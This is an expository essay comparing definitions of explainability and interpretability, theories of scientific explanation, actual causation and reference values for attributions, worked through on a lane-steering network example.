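The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), describes explainability as a system's property of expressing the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. A newer technical specification, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), defines it more broadly, as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note adds that explainability methods may enable people to form interpretations as well as produce explanations. Pure pursuit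 therefore counts as explainable under this definition if the audience can read its formula, even though it expresses nothing beyond its output. In TS 6254, "explainability" covers everything that other authors divide between "explainability" and "interpretability".

It also separates two meanings of "black box". A program can obtain only the outputs of a closed box, whereas an opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability. PilotNet is opaque, but it is not closed to the engineers who hold its weights. A sealed unit running pure pursuit is closed, although the algorithm inside is intrinsically interpretable.

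A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 makes a distinction that matters more for steering, between a "rationale" and a "justification". A rationale is the information on which a system actually based its decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not it affected the system. Either one becomes an explanation when someone expresses it in a way humans can understand. "A van was sticking into the lane" can therefore count as an explanation of PilotNet's command even if the network ignored the van.

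The draft defines a justification as sufficient to choose one decision among the options that the system considers. This definition suits a planner that scores candidate trajectories, but PilotNet computes a single number without comparing options. The van's presence is also not sufficient to choose a steering command of 0.012 over 0.0125; at most, it justifies steering further left than 0.010.

### A map, a sentence and a formula

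Suppose an engineer has computed a saliency map for PilotNet that highlights the van, and a text generator has produced "moving left to pass a parked van" beside the steering command. The pure-pursuit formula is 2 sin(a)/d, as before. The table applies each set of definitions, whose authors did not discuss these cases, to all of them.

| Scheme | Saliency map for PilotNet | Sentence beside the command | Pure-pursuit formula |
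|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | explanation of one output | explanation of one output | model that is its own explanation |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | explainability | explainability | interpretability |
| Rudin | explanation of a black box | explanation of a black box | interpretable model |
| Gilpin and colleagues; Zablocki and colleagues | fairly interpretable, far from complete | very interpretable, far from complete | complete, and interpretable to people who know trigonometry |
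| Saeed and Omlin | explainability; interpretable to an engineer | explainability; interpretable to a passenger | explainability; interpretable to an engineer |
| Rogha; Habiba and colleagues | interpretability | interpretability | explainability |
| NIST (2023) | hard to place, since it shows neither mechanism nor purpose | interpretability | explainability |
| ISO/IEC | explainability, through post-hoc explanation | explainability, through generated text | explainability, through intrinsic interpretability |

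Rudin and Barredo Arrieta et al. call the formula interpretable, while Rogha, NIST and Habiba et al. would call it explainable. This difference is only one of terminology, because they could all agree on what the formula computes and who can follow it. But it matters in a contract. A supplier who promises an "explainable" policy could deliver PilotNet with a saliency map if the word is used as Barredo Arrieta et al. use it, but would have to show how the network produces its output if it is used as Habiba et al. use it.

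Definitions of explainability disagree about whether an explanation must be true of the process that produced the steering command. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues want an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the decision-maker, and NIST's third principle is similar. The ISO/IEC draft allows a justification, which need not accurately describe that process. If a policy explains a command in a sentence, a developer who follows the draft could check the sentence against the road scene, but one who follows NIST would have to check it against the network, which is much harder.

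Rudin disagrees with Gilpin and colleagues about whether an explanation that leaves out most of how a model works is acceptable when lives depend on the model. Gilpin and colleagues would let users trade some completeness for ease of understanding, while Rudin would replace the model.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin's case concerns high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice, medicine and energy, but steering a car on a public road is plainly high-stakes too. The argument can be set out like this:

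1. People who rely on a model for a high-stakes decision need to know what it actually computes.
2. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box everywhere. If it did, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box.
3. Users cannot tell where the two differ. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users don't know when.
4. Even an explanation that reproduces the outputs may rely on different features from the model, or leave out how the model uses them.
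5. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.
6. There is usually an interpretable model of similar accuracy.
7. Developers should therefore use the interpretable model.

For step 4, Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS might produce the same pattern without using race. She also shows saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looks essentially the same. In the steering example, a map could highlight the van equally strongly whether the van raised or lowered the curvature by 0.002.

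COMPAS is also evidence for step 6, because a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts reoffending equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find and correct faults in the data, which improved accuracy considerably more. She has proposed that nobody use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review by Rudin and others, predicts that such a rule would nearly end the use of black boxes for these decisions.

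Step 6 is the hardest to defend for steering from camera images. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tabular data with meaningful features, and she acknowledges that deep learning brings major performance gains in computer vision. She maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and Mumuni and Mumuni, however, accept that there is generally a trade-off between performance and transparency. Pure pursuit doesn't settle the question, because it needs a target point that a neural network may still have to find in the image.

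Step 2 assumes that an explanation is a substitute for the model. That is true of ProPublica's linear approximation, but not of every explanation. The statement "Removing the van lowers the command from 0.012 to 0.010" is exactly true of PilotNet, although it could not replace the network in steering a car. Rudin could object, as in step 4, that the statement omits how the network uses the van. That omission makes the statement incomplete but not wrong, and a user who needs more detail can ask for it.

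When the output is a number, step 3 needs a tolerance, as a prediction test does, because "90% of the time" depends on how close two outputs must be to count as agreeing. A substitute model whose curvature is always 0.0001 too high never agrees exactly with PilotNet, but the error would shift the car sideways by only about a centimetre in a second at 15 m/s.

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, accepts much of Rudin's criticism, including the claim that explanations are necessarily wrong, but denies that developers must choose between interpretable models and explanation methods. Reading an interpretable model may not show which training examples mattered most, how strongly the inputs interact, or how an input would have to change to alter the output. Leblanc therefore recommends applying explanation methods to interpretable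 models, where people can check the results against the model.

The decision tree with 2,048 leaves is a good candidate. A program could search it for the smallest change in the van's position that would alter the command, and an engineer could confirm the answer by following two paths of eleven tests. Leblanc argues that people can verify an explanation of a black box only through further indirect methods and must otherwise trust it blindly. This argument is too strong for claims about behaviour, since anyone with access to PilotNet can run it on the images with and without the van, but it is more convincing for claims about what happens between the image and the command. Leblanc's proposal also assumes that a developer has an interpretable policy that drives well enough, so it depends on step 6 as much as Rudin's does.

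## What makes an answer an explanation

Most of the definitions above use the word "explain" without defining it. Philosophers of science have argued about what counts as an explanation since the 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, their theories are about why things happen, and were not meant to cover explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie. "Why did the policy output 0.012?" is a question about why something happened, but philosophers disagree about what would answer it.

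### Deriving the command from a law

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim treat an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the event. They set four requirements:

1. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises.
2. The premises must include a general law, and the derivation must need it.
3. It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by experiment or observation.
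4. The premises must be true.

Suppose engineers have tested the steering network and found that, on bends like the one in the example, its output always equals the curvature of the lane plus 0.004 for each metre by which a parked vehicle sticks out from the right. The explanation would then be:

- Law: command = lane curvature + 0.004 × intrusion in metres
- Conditions: the lane curvature is 0.010 and the van intrudes by 0.5 m
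- Conclusion: the command is 0.010 + 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.012

Anyone with these premises could have calculated the command in advance. Hempel and Oppenheim require this because they think explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event is already known. They therefore regard "the car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" as incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. "It steered left because there was a van" is incomplete for the same reason.

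A rule about one network may not count as a law. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure", which is a law, with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which could only be true by accident. The steering rule resembles the gas law in that it also covers vans that stick out further than this one. But it holds for only one set of weights, and retraining could make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute about biology, where scientists explain with generalisations that have known exceptions. Some philosophers conclude that explanations don't need laws, and others that laws can be less strict than Hempel supposed.

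A more serious problem is that some derivations run in the wrong direction. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow. One can also derive the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Tyre marks raise the same problem for steering. If a car leaves marks on a dusty road, an investigator can measure their radius as 83 m and work out that the curvature was 0.012 and the front wheels were at 1.92°. The premises are true and the geometry is general, but the marks don't explain the steering, because the steering produced them. Hempel and Oppenheim require the conditions to hold before the event or at the same time, which might exclude marks left afterwards but would not exclude the shadow, since it is there at the same time as the flagpole.

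A valid derivation from true premises can also fail to explain its conclusion if a premise includes an irrelevant condition. All salt touched by a witch's wand dissolves in water, but the wand does not make it dissolve. Likewise, "whenever the radio is on and this image reaches the network, the command is 0.012" is true and allows a valid derivation, but the radio does not affect the command.

### Causes and interventions

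Both problems disappear if an explanation has to be about causes. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". Neither the marks on the road nor the radio is part of the command's causal history.

The history also includes light from the van reaching the camera and changing the pixel values, somebody parking the van there and, possibly, the drivers in the training recordings steering round parked vehicles. Lewis would accept any of these as explanatory, provided it is true. In his example of a car crash, one person blames a bald tyre, another the driver's drunkenness and a third the driver's upbringing. He thinks they disagree only about which part of the history matters most for their purposes.

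Lewis also counts very vague information as explanatory. A doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" tells the patient something, since this rules out a plot in which opium is inert and the merchants secretly administer a real sedative. By the same standard, "the network tends to steer away from vehicles" is a small piece of explanation, because it rules out a remote operator having taken over the steering. Few answers would fail this standard. Lewis acknowledges that explanatory information varies in worth, but his thesis gives no criterion for which information an engineer should want.

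The Stanford Encyclopedia describes James Woodward's theory as connecting explanation with information that is useful for manipulation and control. An explanation of this kind would state how intervening on the scene changes the steering command. For example, removing the van would lower the command to 0.010, and moving the van so that it intrudes by only 25 cm would lower the command to 0.011. Wiping away the tyre marks would not change the command, so the marks do not explain it.

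Interventions can also expose a rule that predicts well for the wrong reason. Suppose the edit that removed the van also removed its shadow, and the network was responding to the shadow. The rule about intruding vehicles would still predict the command on sunny days, because vans and shadows appear together. An engineer who erased the van but left the shadow would find that the output stayed at 0.012.

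### Mechanisms

Intervening on the image does not show what happens between the image and the command. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, argue that explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produced it. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting to finishing conditions. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the voltage of the second cell. If researchers draw the stages as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is.

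For the steering network, a mechanistic explanation might be: "The edge of the van activates a group of units in the third convolutional layer. These activate units in a later layer that also respond to the right-hand lane marking, and those raise the output by 0.002." This example is invented, and it would count as an explanation only if experiments showed that the units behave this way. The statement "remove the van and the command falls to 0.010" gives a change to the input and the resulting output, but none of the steps between them. Machamer and colleagues call it "artificial and impoverished" to describe mechanisms solely in terms of inputs, outputs, changes of state and the like. Their cases come from neurobiology and molecular biology, and they leave open how far the analysis applies elsewhere.

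William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Under this definition, an engineer explaining the network would also have to state its function. That function could plausibly be "reproducing human steering" or "keeping the car in its lane", and the choice could change the account of what a unit contributes.

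### Answers to a question

Bas van Fraassen defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and rejected the search for a single relation that makes an answer explanatory. In his theory, the context determines which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what kind of information is relevant. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know what bent it, or what purpose the shape serves in a power station.

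A passenger who asks "why 0.012?" may mean "rather than the 0.010 that the bend needs" and regard things on the road as relevant, so "because of the van" is a good answer. A developer who uses the same words may mean "rather than the 0.010 that last month's version produced" and regard changes to the training data as relevant, so the developer needs an answer like "we added recordings of drivers passing parked vehicles". *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) reports that van Fraassen takes such a question to presuppose that the event happened, that none of the alternatives did, and that the answer is true and relevant. Van Fraassen also requires the answer to favour the event over the alternatives. "The road bends left" is true but does not favour 0.012 over 0.010.

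Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory puts no limits on what counts as relevant. A questioner could treat the positions of the stars as relevant to the time of somebody's death, and the stars would then explain it. Similarly, a believer in numerology could treat the van's number plate as relevant to the car's steering. Van Fraassen can reply that current science excludes such relations. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply helps little when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything.

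Van Fraassen also tried to show that context can reverse the direction of an explanation. In his story, someone chose the height of a tower so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow appears to explain the height. Similarly, a stunt driver might steer at 0.012 to leave an arc of radius 83 m in the dust. Kitcher and Salmon answered that the wish for the shadow explains the height, and that wish came before the tower. In the same way, the driver's wish for the arc came before the steering and explains it. Context can therefore determine which question someone is asking without changing what causes what.

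### Every weight and every multiplication

The theories disagree about whether a list of all the network's weights, the image's pixel values and every arithmetic step from them to the output of 0.012 counts as an explanation.

The list meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements. The network's formula is general because it gives an output for every image, and the formula and the pixel values together entail the exact command. By their standards, the list is a better explanation than the rule about intruding vehicles, which might fail on an unusual bend.

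The list also counts as an explanation on Lewis's account, because its steps are links in the causal chain between image and command. It implies what the network would output for any altered image, so it contains the answers to all of Woodward's questions about interventions on the pixels, although someone would still have to work out which pixels belong to the van, replace them and redo the whole calculation. The list has no missing arrows either. The definition of a mechanism doesn't by itself fix how finely to divide the network, and Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the mechanistic approach needs further constraints.

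For van Fraassen, whether the list of calculations is an explanation depends on the question. The list is useless to the passenger. But suppose two computers run the same network on the same image, and one outputs 0.012 while the other outputs 0.013. An engineer who asks why the outputs differ can compare the two lists line by line to find the faulty multiplication, which a shorter explanation might have left out.

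Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". "Fatal" seems too strong for the engineer with the faulty computer, but it fits the passenger's question. Many of the multiplications in the early layers deal with sky, trees and the far side of the road, and give the same results with or without the van. Nothing in the list marks them as irrelevant. To explain the van's effect, somebody has to compare the list with the list for the image without the van and find what changed. Miller similarly found that people rarely, if ever, expect an explanation to give the complete cause, and that they select one or two causes from a very large number.

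### Simple models of a complicated policy

Developers who want something shorter than the full list often fit a simple model to the network's behaviour. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares this practice with the philosophical accounts and concludes that most such models resemble scientific models more than explanations. Newtonian physics, for example, is accurate enough for most everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales, and it is useful to people who know those limits.

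The rule "lane curvature plus 0.004 per metre of intrusion" might be a model of this kind. Suppose it matches the network up to an intrusion of 0.8 m, but at 1.5 m it gives 0.016 while the network outputs 0.011. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse that applies here. The rise in curvature with small intrusions is a positive analogy, a property that the rule and the network share. The behaviour at 1.5 m is a negative analogy, a property they don't share. If nobody has tested the rule at night, its behaviour at night is a neutral analogy, because nobody knows whether the network matches it.

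Within its range, the rule lets an engineer answer more "what if" questions than an explanation of a single command would. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that local approximations can be explanatory, but only if their limits are documented and recipients understand those limits. A passenger who hears the rule without the 0.8 m limit would trust it even for the obstacles where it fails.

Mittelstadt and colleagues are more lenient than Rudin, since they ask only for a well-tested statement of where the simple model and the black box agree. They also differ from Hempel and Oppenheim, arguing that people who call for explainable AI want everyday explanations, which need no scientific laws and at most describe causal relationships among a model's variables. Hempel and Oppenheim could still accept the steering rule if the premises included its range, because adding "up to 0.8 m" makes the false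 generalisation true.

The hard part for steering is establishing the range, because the network receives thousands of pixel values, while the rule has only one input for intrusion. The weather, the road surface or the colour of the van could each set a limit that nobody has looked for.

### Two lane markings

Causal theories need a test for when one thing caused another. Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The van counts as a cause under this test, because the command would not have been 0.012 without it.

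Now suppose that the van has gone and the network detects the bend from the lane markings. It outputs 0.010 if it detects at least one of the two markings and zero if it detects neither. Both are visible. If an engineer erases only one, the command is still 0.010, so neither marking passes the "but for" test. Yet without both markings, the car would have gone straight on. A rough counterfactual condition for explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* avoids this problem only by excluding cases with more than one causal path or a back-up cause.

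Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause", meaning the cause of a particular event, to handle such cases. It represents the situation by variables and by equations that determine each variable from others. Here L is 1 if the left marking is visible and 0 if not, R does the same for the right marking, and the equation for the command is

command = 0.010 if L = 1 or R = 1, and 0 otherwise.

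Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and recalculating everything that depends on it. The Halpern-Pearl definition of causality has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares them. All three require that the cause and the effect actually happened, and that the cause contains nothing superfluous. They differ in the remaining condition, which is a more flexible "but for" test.

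The 2001 and 2005 versions allow the test to be run in circumstances that did not occur. If R is set to 0, as if the right marking were missing, the command is 0.010 when L = 1 and zero when L = 0, so the left marking makes a difference. Both versions also require the left marking to be sufficient. It is, because when L = 1 the command is 0.010 whether R is 0 or its actual value of 1. The left marking is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the right.

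The 2015 version allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. With R held at 1, setting L to 0 does not change the command, so the left marking alone is not a cause. Setting both L and R to 0 does change the command, so the pair is the cause and each marking is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under this version.

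The result changes again if the equations describe what happens inside the network. Suppose one group of units is active when only the left marking is visible, a second when only the right is visible, and a third when both are. In the actual scene, only the third group is active. If we hold the first two groups at zero and remove either marking, the third group switches off and the command falls to zero. Each marking is therefore a cause by itself, even under the 2015 version.

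A different network might use the right marking only as a back-up, through units that are inactive in the actual scene and become active when the left marking is missing. If we hold those units at zero, removing the left marking makes the command fall to zero. Removing the right marking still makes no difference, so only the left marking is a cause.

| Test | Left marking | Right marking | The pair |
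|---|---|---|---|
| "But for" | not a cause | not a cause | a cause, if counted as one event |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | cause | cause | more than is needed |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause |
| 2015, with a group of units for each combination | cause | cause | more than is needed |
| 2015, with the right marking as a back-up | cause | not a cause | more than is needed |

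These networks all give the same output as each other for every combination of visible markings. An engineer can therefore discover that the markings matter together by editing images alone, but needs evidence about the network's units to tell whether it used one marking and kept the other as a backup.

Halpern regards it as a feature that causation depends on which variables somebody chose to include, since including the units shows that the engineer cares how the command came about as well as whether it did. One might object that a fact about causation should not depend on that choice. Halpern does not prove that his definition is the right one and says that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. The earlier versions also give awkward results, since both count an antidote as a cause of someone's survival when nobody had put poison in the coffee. The 2015 version does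 not count the antidote as a cause on its own. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts of causation, but also describes severe criticism and dozens of attempts to improve on them. It compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest.

Steering complicates the calculation in two ways. In a real network, erasing one marking would probably change the output slightly, say from 0.0100 to 0.0099. Each marking would then pass the "but for" test for "the command was exactly 0.0100" but fail it for "the command was about 0.010". The equations also rule out feedback, which doesn't matter for a single image and command, but closed-loop driving would need separate variables for each moment.

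### Explaining the command and justifying it

"Why did it steer at 0.012?" can also be a request for what the ISO/IEC draft calls a justification. An answer might be that the van stuck out into the lane and there was room to pass it further to the left. This answer describes only the road, so it would be just as true if a human driver or a random number generator had produced the command.

The justification is that 0.012 was a suitable command, given the van's position and a rule about safe clearance. To derive that the network would output 0.012, we also have to assume that the network outputs suitable commands, which is often what the person asking wants to find out.

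Confusing a good reason for a command with an explanation of it can make people trust a policy too much. Suppose again that the network responded to the van's shadow. "It moved left to leave the van some room" gives a good reason for the command, but a passenger who takes it as an explanation will expect the car to do the same under cloud. With no shadow, the network outputs 0.010 and the car passes 22 cm closer to the van.

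It can also lead an engineer to reject a true explanation. Suppose the network outputs 0.012 on an empty bend because of a dark patch of new tarmac on the right. "It steered left because of the tarmac" is then correct, but it sounds wrong because tarmac is no reason to steer left. An engineer who expects explanations to make sense of the steering may keep looking for a better one and miss that the network's response to the tarmac is the fault that needs fixing. A bad command can also have a good explanation. If a lorry is coming the other way, the car shouldn't move left, but the van may still explain why it did.

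A command's suitability can be part of its causal history in one way. Lewis says that "we have lungs because they keep us alive" is a causal explanation in disguise, since it conveys that our lungs were produced by some process that tends to produce life-sustaining organs. "It steers left of vans because that leaves them room" could likewise convey that human drivers left room for vans and that training copied them. Whether this is true depends on the recordings and the training, so the road scene alone can't confirm it. It would also explain only why the network tends to steer left of vans, and the shadow could still have triggered the command of 0.012.

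## Reference values, tolerances and counterfactuals for a numerical output

Van Fraassen's idea is that people who ask "why?" have alternatives in mind. This is easy to apply to a classifier, because the alternatives are its other labels. A steering command of 0.012 has no such list of alternatives, so someone has to choose one.

### Fact and foil

Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who distinguished three kinds of transparency) shows how much an explanation depends on the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not. The government's failure to store enough food might explain that.

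Under Lipton's Difference Condition, which Miller quotes in his survey of explanation research, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose the camera recorded the same bend yesterday without the van, and the policy output 0.010. The van can explain why today's command is different, because it was there only today, whereas the bend was a cause of both commands.

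Lipton prefers this to two other accounts. Temple's explains why P happened and then adds that P ruled out Q. But an output of 0.012 rules out every other number equally, so Temple's explanation would be the same whether the foil was 0.010 or zero. David Lewis looked for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had also invited him, when it would no longer explain his choice.

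Lipton admits that his account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two recorded images. One of his harder cases is a particle that a field deflects from a straight line. The foil there is only what would have happened without the field. Steering round the van is a similar case if nobody has recorded the empty bend, because an engineer then has to edit the van out of the image.

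He also leaves open which differences to cite when the two cases differ in several ways that have opposing effects. This choice is easier with a numerical output. If a van raised the steering command by 0.003 and low sun lowered it by 0.001, an explanation can give both effects, with their signs, and the net change of 0.002.

### Does every question have a foil?

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) gives two reasons why people ask contrastive questions. The first is that an event has often surprised them. The foil is what they expected, so the person answering can use it to work out what the questioner has misunderstood. The second is that contrastive answers are simpler, because they can leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common.

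The experiments in Miller's survey support this. In user studies of software that adapts to its surroundings, Lim and Dey found that people often asked "why not ...?". Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people pick out abnormal conditions as explanations, and later experiments supported this. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger shuttle's explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, because every shuttle launches into oxygen but most have sound seals. Likewise, the van seems a better explanation than the bend, because the car meets the bend on every trip.

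People can easily name most of these foils, such as leaving a door closed instead of opening it. Few passengers could name a curvature, so the evidence that people think in contrasts doesn't show that they have a particular number in mind.

Some philosophers doubt that a foil is always needed. David-Hillel Ruben regards "why did it happen rather than not?" as a long-winded way of asking "why did it happen?". Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, distinguish four kinds of question. Applied to steering, they are:

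- Plain fact: why did the policy output 0.012?
- Between properties: why did it output 0.012 rather than 0.010?
- Between objects: why did this version output 0.012 when last month's version output 0.010?
- Between times: why does it output 0.012 now when it output 0.010 a second ago?

Van Bouwel and Weber think people usually ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something unexpected happens. They deny that every plain-fact question has a hidden foil.

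A plain-fact question is hard to answer usefully, even though it may be what people mean to ask. Miller reports Lipton's argument that explaining "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P. For steering, "not 0.012" includes both 0.0119 and a hard right turn, so a full answer would list nearly every weight and multiplication. A shorter answer has to omit some of these, and a foil gives a reason for omitting them.

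### The unit and the reference value

In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) apply these ideas to models that output numbers. They focus on attributions, which divide a model's output among its input features, and object to using methods designed for classifiers without adapting them.

One recommendation is that an explanation keep the unit of the output. A classifier's score usually has no unit that is meaningful to a user, so people often treat its attributions only as a picture or a ranking. If a model predicts a price, however, attributions can show how much money each feature added. This requires conservation, which means that the contributions add up to the quantity being explained. Sensitivities don't meet this requirement. If a steering command rises by 0.004 m⁻¹ for each metre that a van intrudes, that figure measures how strongly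 the command responds to the intrusion, not how much of the command the intrusion contributed.

For steering, the contributions would be curvatures, so an engineer could convert the van's 0.002 into 22 cm of sideways movement. The contributions would not add up if they were converted to turning radii, which is another reason to prefer 1/r. The bend alone gives a radius of 100 m and the van alone would give 500 m, but together they give 83 m.

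They also recommend making the reference value part of the question. In their example, two bidders in an auction offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. With a reference of zero, both bidders get roughly half the credit for the price. If the bids are the same but the seller has set a minimum price of 1,000, the question becomes why the price is 1,100 rather than 1,000, and only the first bidder contributes to the difference.

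Letzgus and colleagues reject the alternative of treating "did the price exceed 1,000?" as a classification and explaining the answer "yes", because very different functions can have the same boundary. For example, the price squared divided by 1,000 exceeds 1,000 exactly when the price does, but it exaggerates how far a high price is above the boundary. An explanation of "the policy steered more than 0.010" would have the same problem, because the policy could have steered 0.011 or 0.030.

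### The van and the bend

The rule from the previous section can serve as a toy policy:

command = lane curvature + 0.004 × intrusion in metres

Its two contributions are easy to calculate. If the reference scene has lane curvature k′ and a van intruding by w′ metres, then

contribution of the bend = 0.010 − k′

contribution of the van = 0.004 × (0.5 − w′)

Compared with a straight, empty road, where the command is zero, the bend contributes 0.010 and the van 0.002. Compared with the same bend without a van, where the command is 0.010, the van contributes 0.002 and the bend nothing. The van's effect is the same size in both comparisons, but it is 17% of the total in the first and 100% in the second, so both percentages can describe the same command.

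Scenes with the same reference value can lead to different explanations. The toy policy outputs 0.010 on the empty bend, but also for the same van on a gentler bend with a radius of 125 m, since 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010. Compared with this second scene, the bend contributes 0.002 and the van nothing. Letzgus and colleagues note that a model may output the reference value at many inputs, and they suggest averaging over several of them, which reduces the bias from choosing one but takes more computation. Averaging over the empty bend and the gentler bend would give the van and the bend 0.001 each, which answers neither "why didn't it just follow the lane?" nor "why did it turn more sharply than on the last bend?". An explanation should therefore describe the reference scene as well as give its value.

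### Building the reference into a network

With a real network, an engineer can't read the contributions off a formula. Letzgus and colleagues first define a new function, the model's output minus the reference value, and explain that instead. In a neural network, the subtraction changes only one constant in the last layer. The methods they study work backwards from the output through the layers and usually leave constants unexplained, so the contributions hardly change.

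Adjusting the contributions afterwards does not work well. For the toy policy, the contributions relative to zero are 0.010 for the bend and 0.002 for the van. Shrinking both in proportion, so that they add up to 0.002, gives the bend 0.0017 and the van 0.0003. Subtracting the same amount from each instead gives the bend 0.005 and the van −0.003, as if the van had made the car steer right. Both results add up to the difference from the reference, as required, so passing that check doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

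Letzgus and colleagues propose two better methods. In retraining, they train a second network on examples in a chosen range to output the difference from the reference value. They freeze the constants in the last layer, or penalise changes to them, so that training can't just shift a constant. In restructuring, they rewrite the last two layers without changing what the network computes. They look for a level t such that the weighted sum of all units' activity above t equals the reference value, and then explain only the activity below t. This removes most of the influence of very active units, which probably represent something coarse, such as the overall size of the output.

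In the auction, one unit holds the sum of the bids (2,000), another holds the difference between them (200), and the network adds half of each to get 1,100. With a reference of 1,000, t is 100, so each unit keeps an activity of 100 and contributes 50. The sum's share of the explanation falls from 91% to 50%. That is a big improvement, although we might have hoped for the sum to drop out altogether.

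Restructuring and retraining were tested on five datasets with 4 to 13 inputs and compared with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. Restructuring's error was more than 22% lower than that of proportional shrinking, and retraining's was 17% lower. The errors were still considerable, with restructuring scoring between 0.12 and 0.61 on a scale where 1 is as bad as dividing the difference at random.

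Their test on photographs of faces is closer to steering, because the network takes an image and outputs one number, the person's age. With a reference age of 10, the whole face of a 96-year-old contributed to the prediction, but with a reference age of 80, mainly the area around the eyes did. Similarly, a steering map with a reference of zero might highlight most of the road, while one with a reference of 0.010 might pick out the van. But Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the effect of changing the reference age with only three faces, and say user studies are still needed to show whether people benefit.

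A retrained network can behave differently from the original on unusual inputs, which would matter more for a car. In a chemistry experiment, the original and retrained networks were about equally accurate on ordinary molecules. But when the researchers stretched one bond in a molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. An explanation of a retrained steering network could likewise be wrong about the network driving the car, especially in an unusual scene. Restructuring avoids this because it doesn't change the network's output for any image, but it requires a particular arrangement of the last layers.

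### Which reference should a steering explanation use?

The table gives five reference values for the toy policy's command of 0.012. To calculate the average, we assume that one in five recordings of the bend has a van like this one. We also assume that the human driver steers 0.013.

| Reference | Value | Difference to explain | From the bend | From the van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, empty road | 0 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
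| Same bend without a van | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Average command on this bend | 0.0104 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Previous command, with the van already in view | 0.012 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human driver in the same scene | 0.013 | −0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The easiest reference to define is driving straight ahead, which means zero curvature on every road. A classifier's decision often changes at a score of zero, but zero curvature is not a threshold of that kind, and on this bend it would leave the car more than a metre off course after one second. This reference suits someone who wants to know whether the policy responded to the bend at all, but on any sharp corner the road's shape will have a much larger effect than anything else in the explanation.

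The average depends on the place, but also on how common vans are there. If one is parked there every day, the average is 0.012 and the van explains nothing. That could be a sensible answer for a commuter, who already expects the car to move left there, but it would be a bad one for an engineer checking whether the policy responds to vans. The problem with an average over all roads is that left and right bends largely cancel out, which brings it close to straight ahead.

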